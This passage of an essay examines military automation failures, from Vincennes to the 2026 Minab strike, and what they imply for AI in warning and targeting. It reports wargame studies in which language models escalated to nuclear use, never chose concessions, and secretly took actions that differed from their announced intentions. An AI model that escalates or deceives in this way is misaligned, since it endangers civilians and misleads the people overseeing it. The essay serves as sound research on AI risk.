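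The crews differed mainly in how they used their computers. Rogers's officers believed one another over correct data. Gettysburg's crew believed an incomplete picture because they thought the equipment behind it was working, which is closer to what Patriot crews did in 2003. Gettysburg's operators needed a prominent warning that IFF had failed, and the outgoing watch could have told them. Better altitude displays would not have corrected the mistake.

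The Navy also judged its officers differently. Fogarty recommended no discipline in 1988, but the Navy removed Captain Justin Hodges from command of Gettysburg about a month after the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, signed the later investigation and criticized himself in it for failing to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and inexperience. This finding was broader than Fogarty's, but blaming the captain most heavily does not explain why the fleet sent him to sea with faulty IFF software.

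In February 2024, before the Gettysburg incident, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, according to Business Insider. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of March 2, 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six people aboard ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which many people took to mean a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* described the Patriot explanation as the general consensus and used the case to warn about AI, but it also noted a newspaper report that a fighter jet was responsible.

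The evidence now favors a Kuwaiti F/A-18, rather than a Patriot, as the source of the friendly fire. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites reports by The Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine, both based on people familiar with the matter. The Journal's sources said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. Videos described in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and damage that fits a small heat-seeking missile better than a Patriot interceptor. Nobody has confirmed the videos are authentic, but they are consistent with the anonymous accounts. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) later stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Congressional Research Service's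 October update does not identify the weapon.

No one has yet explained how a pilot could make the same mistake three times at close range. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to The War Zone that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that barely plausible. No published inquiry has found that automation played any part. If the reports are right, the case is evidence about fighter pilots and the people who direct them, and should not count against Patriot or in favor of the argument about AI.

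An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

### Ukraine International Flight 752

A shootdown by a less automated ground system helps show which errors depend on automation. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. A Tor can track targets automatically, but by Iran's account the operator judged the plane hostile and chose to fire.

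Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission. Iran had also left its airspace open to airliners. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for underestimating known risks. Since Iran controlled most of the evidence, its account of the unit's mistakes is less reliable than the recorded data from Vincennes.

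If that account is right, the accident closely resembles the earlier ones. The misaligned radar gave a real aircraft the wrong position, much as the IFF console on Vincennes had assigned a real reply to the wrong aircraft. Like the battery that shot down the Tornado, the unit had no working link to its headquarters. An isolated crew that expected an attack could shoot down an airliner without a computer making the decision to fire. More automation might have prevented the accident by matching the track to a scheduled flight, but it might also have made a second shootdown easier.

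### Which errors returned

There are no public reports of three earlier faults recurring: simulated attacks appearing on NORAD's live display, test messages turning into missile counts, and track numbers moving from an airliner to another aircraft within minutes. Each had a narrow technical cause that engineers could remove. But faults this specific might not have recurred even without repairs, so their absence is only modest evidence that the repairs worked.

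IFF failures contributed to shootdowns in 1988, 2003 and 2024. In 1988 a reply was assigned to the wrong aircraft, in 2003 a transponder was dead, and in 2024 a ship did not properly display replies. Replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5 was not a general fix for any of these problems, because each involved equipment or procedures around the code as well as the code itself. Doubts and better information also failed to reach the person firing in 1988, on April 2, 2003, and in 2024. These problems cross the boundaries between ships, aircraft and services, so no single program office can fix them.

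This is less damning than it sounds, because by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown the Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times. One mistaken episode in about 200 attacks is 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.01 to 3 percent, far below Patriot's rate per engagement in 2003. The comparison is loose, because an attack may involve several missiles and a ship does not always fire. However, for most of the 36 years between Vincennes and Gettysburg, Aegis crews rarely had to decide in combat whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, so those years could not show that the corrections had worked. The first year of sustained fighting in the Red Sea exposed an IFF fault across the fleet.

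## What a few installations show about the risk from AI

One cruiser killed 290 people in 1988, and another, with faulty IFF equipment, shot down a friendly jet in 2024. One set of computers in Cheyenne Mountain produced all of NORAD's false warnings of mass attack. Some people infer from these cases that the danger from AI does not depend on how widely it is used. A few AI systems in warning centers and air defense units could cause a disaster while most workplaces still hardly used AI.

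The cases show that automation at a few installations can be enough to create a serious risk. But anyone forecasting such a risk from AI also has to assume that armed forces will put it in similar positions early, and that it will make grave errors there often enough to matter. The record of older computers provides only indirect evidence about either assumption.

### The arithmetic

The argument is easier to examine as a product:

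expected harm = positions × decisions per position × error rate × harm per error

The table shows this for the four cases. For the warning centers, each hour on watch counts as one decision about whether an attack is under way. An asterisk marks a guess or a figure based on a partial count.

| Case | Positions | Decisions per position | Errors | Deaths per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NORAD, 1979–80 | 1 center | 17,544 hours | 4 false mass attacks | 0 |
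| Soviet satellites, 1983 | 1 center | about 6,500 hours* | 1 known* | 0 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | American ships in the Gulf | 150 aircraft challenged in a month, by all ships together* | 1 | 290 |
| Patriot, 2003 | about 60 batteries | 41,000 flights* | 2 | 1.5 |

Multiplying across each row only reproduces the death tolls of 0, 0, 290 and 3, because the error rates come from the same events. The formula is more useful for estimating future risk, but the zeros for the warning centers are misleading for that purpose, because the harm from a false nuclear alarm has to include the war it might have started.

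Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, that a warning center has one serious false alarm a year, and that each false alarm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to war. The expected toll from that one center is 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that a medical program makes 1,000 decisions a year in each of 100,000 clinics, that one decision in 10,000 is wrong, and that one error in 100 is fatal. The expected toll from all the clinics together is 100 deaths a year, a tenth of the toll from the warning center.

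All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends on the chance that a false alarm leads to war. If that chance is 1 in 10 million, the warning center's expected toll falls to 10 deaths a year, and the clinics become the greater danger. No record of harmless alarms would let us distinguish that chance from the one assumed earlier, since NORAD's six threat assessment conferences are too few to rule out even a risk of 1 in 10. The arithmetic cannot establish how large the danger is, but it does show that the number of installations is a poor measure of it.

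### Slow adoption and other objections

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that society will have time to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, because organizations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. One of their examples was a hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alerts. If they are right, the positions where an error would be catastrophic should be among the last to get AI, after institutions have learned from less harmful mistakes elsewhere. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, lists slow adoption in safety-critical areas among the essay's good points.

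The 2025 essay explicitly left out military AI, partly because so much about it is classified. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can use it to do harm without waiting for an organization to adopt it. Anyone who expects armies to adopt AI slowly is extending the argument beyond what Kapoor and Narayanan claimed.

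The history of warning systems partly supports that extension. Military procurement can be slow, as when NORAD kept computers through most of the 1980s that auditors had wanted replaced since 1978. But it can also put immature systems on duty. NORAD had used those same computers for live warnings before they reached initial operation, and the Soviet satellites had been in service for only nine months when they raised their false alarm.

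Recent experience is similarly mixed. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its effort to analyze intelligence with AI, in 2017. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the resulting targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, became a permanent program only in March 2026, nine years later. But by that month the military was already using Maven to choose targets in Iran, and the commentary says it supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes there.

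People and redundant equipment contained every nuclear false alarm, which is the best reason for optimism about the risk from AI. Those safeguards have to survive the introduction of AI. Officers rejected the false attack of November 1979 because they could look at the sensor data directly. If AI combined all the sensor data into one assessment and officers stopped looking at anything else, the warning center would lose most of what they contributed, even though they were still on duty.

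Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over attempts to restrict AI, which they consider brittle because such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. The warning cases support their concern about chokepoints, since the worst faults at NORAD were in computers that handled everyone's data. But resilience partly means recovering afterwards, and societies could recover little after a nuclear exchange, so the redundancy in nuclear warning has to work before anyone launches.

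Critics can also object that these four cases are famous because they went wrong. That matters a great deal for estimating how often such systems err, but less for judging whether a few of them can do serious harm, because one case is enough to show that they can.

The systems also prevented harm. If even one of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 would otherwise have killed as many people as the Scud at Dhahran did, Patriot saved far more people than the three it killed. A fair version of the product would subtract the harm the system prevents. Subtracting it could well make more automation the safer choice for air defense. Nuclear warning systems have never had a real attack to report, so their benefit lies in deterrence, which is much harder to measure.

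### Fixed rules and machine learning

Much of what went wrong in these cases had little to do with how the software classified objects. NORAD sent test messages in the same format as attack warnings, a data link reused a track number, and Patriot did not match its track of the F-18 with a correct one from another aircraft. AI would be connected to the same kind of equipment. *Machine Failing* similarly argues that past failures of military software are a sensible place to start, because military AI will still be software.

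Machine learning would make testing harder. An engineer could read Patriot's written criteria for an anti-radiation missile and ask whether a descending jet might meet them. A machine-learning classifier's criteria are not written down but spread across a very large number of learned values, so testers have to rely mainly on trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without an error, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Ding cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defense systems need very different software settings for field tests and for combat.

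Training data are a particular problem for nuclear warning. Nobody has recorded a real missile attack on the United States, so developers would have to train a classifier on test launches and simulated raids. Such a classifier might assign its highest confidence to a realistic simulation like the one that reached NORAD's display in 1979.

Machine learning makes failures harder to explain, but failures in the older systems were sometimes hard to explain too. Engineers traced the false alarms of June 1980 to one small computer because they could compare what went into it with what came out. But NORAD never reproduced the failure of November 1979, even though its engineers could inspect the whole system.

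Software that follows a list of rules and software trained on examples can both fail on unfamiliar inputs. The Soviet satellite software had no adequate rule for sunlight reflected at a rare angle. A classifier trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have rejected it, and might handle ordinary clutter better than any list of rules. But it is difficult to predict how a classifier would treat something unlike its training data. An enemy could also search for inputs that it would misclassify. Researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier misidentify it.

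Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other before the F-18 shootdown, but they had the same kind of radar and software. AI could spread this problem to systems that look different but share an underlying model. The two independent sensors in the earlier example raised a joint false alarm once in a million hours. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared model and occurred in both at once, joint false alarms would happen about once in 10,000 hours, 100 times as often.

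Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also produce arguments. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol, and Petrov saw a reliability rating he had technical reasons to doubt. A language model could give an officer several fluent paragraphs on why a warning is real. This might help, because the explanation can contain a claim the officer can check. It might also make a wrong assessment more convincing, especially when there is no time to check it.

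The general lessons therefore apply best to AI. They are to keep an independent source of evidence, to make it visible to the person deciding, and to consider what the system does if that person does nothing. The measured error rates and the fixes for specific faults don't transfer. For example, a check for corrupted messages would not catch a wrong assessment that arrived intact.

### AI and the rules in 2026

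Armed forces have disclosed little about whether they use machine learning in missile warning or in the software that controls when Patriot or Aegis fires. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The best-documented military use of AI is choosing targets on the ground. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

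The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but senior officials have to review most new ones before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts from this review supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as they do not target people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fall within this exemption. The exemption has a good reason, since there is no time to deliberate over each incoming missile, but it covers the conditions under which the F-18 shootdown happened.

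In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements. The US-China statement is not a treaty, and there is no way to verify compliance.

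These promises would have changed nothing in 1979, 1980 or 1983, when the computers falsely reported an attack but people controlled the decision to launch throughout. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy went somewhat further, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But NORAD also had people in the loop during its false alarms. A more useful rule would require that the officers assessing a warning can see evidence that has not passed through the AI.

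### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have put language models in the role of a leader or adviser during a nuclear crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models chose from 27 preset options over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to escalate suddenly, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons.

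In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or exceeded a given level of escalation.

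| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, so time pressure alone may not explain the difference.

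The percentages for all-out war represent only three outcomes, and two of them were accidents. To represent a technical failure or miscommunication, Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side whose action had changed. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. It had described the nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited", an example of how reasonable a language model can make an extreme recommendation sound.

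Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on single decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

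These results are much less alarming than Payne's, and the length of the games explains only part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them at least once in 28 percent of games that long. Payne's three models did so in 76 percent. The rest of the difference presumably comes from having an opponent to beat and sometimes a deadline.

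The models' inconsistency may be more relevant to warning systems. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes answers vary, so a more tightly controlled system would be steadier. But the answers also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

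The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of an escalating conflict and asked for a final move, changing only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. An officer who asked for advice in English would have no way of noticing this difference.

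These studies are weak evidence about what a model would do in a real crisis. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, and all nine took part only when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. Developers have also released newer models since. None of the studies was designed to measure whether a model can recognize a false alarm, the task that NORAD's officers and Petrov faced. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving models realistic sensor reports, some corrupted, and counting false alarms and misses.

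### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) compared the death toll with that of Flight 655.

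The most detailed account of AI's role comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. As EconoTimes summarizes it, military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended the site as a target. Some staff at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

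Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* says outdated intelligence was the likely cause and that people now blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). If so, Anthropic knew even less about its model's use in combat than Raytheon had known about how long Patriot crews ran their computers.

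Palantir's statement and Bloomberg's account can both be true, because software that correctly processes an outdated record will recommend the wrong building. People can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after its planners relied on outdated databases. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the claim that AI caused the Minab strike remains unproven.

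Speed is the more plausible contribution. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, though many people presumably worked in parallel. In terms of the product, Maven is one platform with a very large number of decisions. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong and nobody caught it, 13,500 strikes would include 13 or 14 on the wrong target. Planners working by hand might have been wrong more often, but they could not have chosen as many targets in the same time.

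Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's center on autonomy and AI, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a person or a machine decides. The Navy published most of its findings on Vincennes within two months. Nine months after Minab, the public still could not check whether the planners had any evidence in front of them, apart from the outdated record, that the building was a school.
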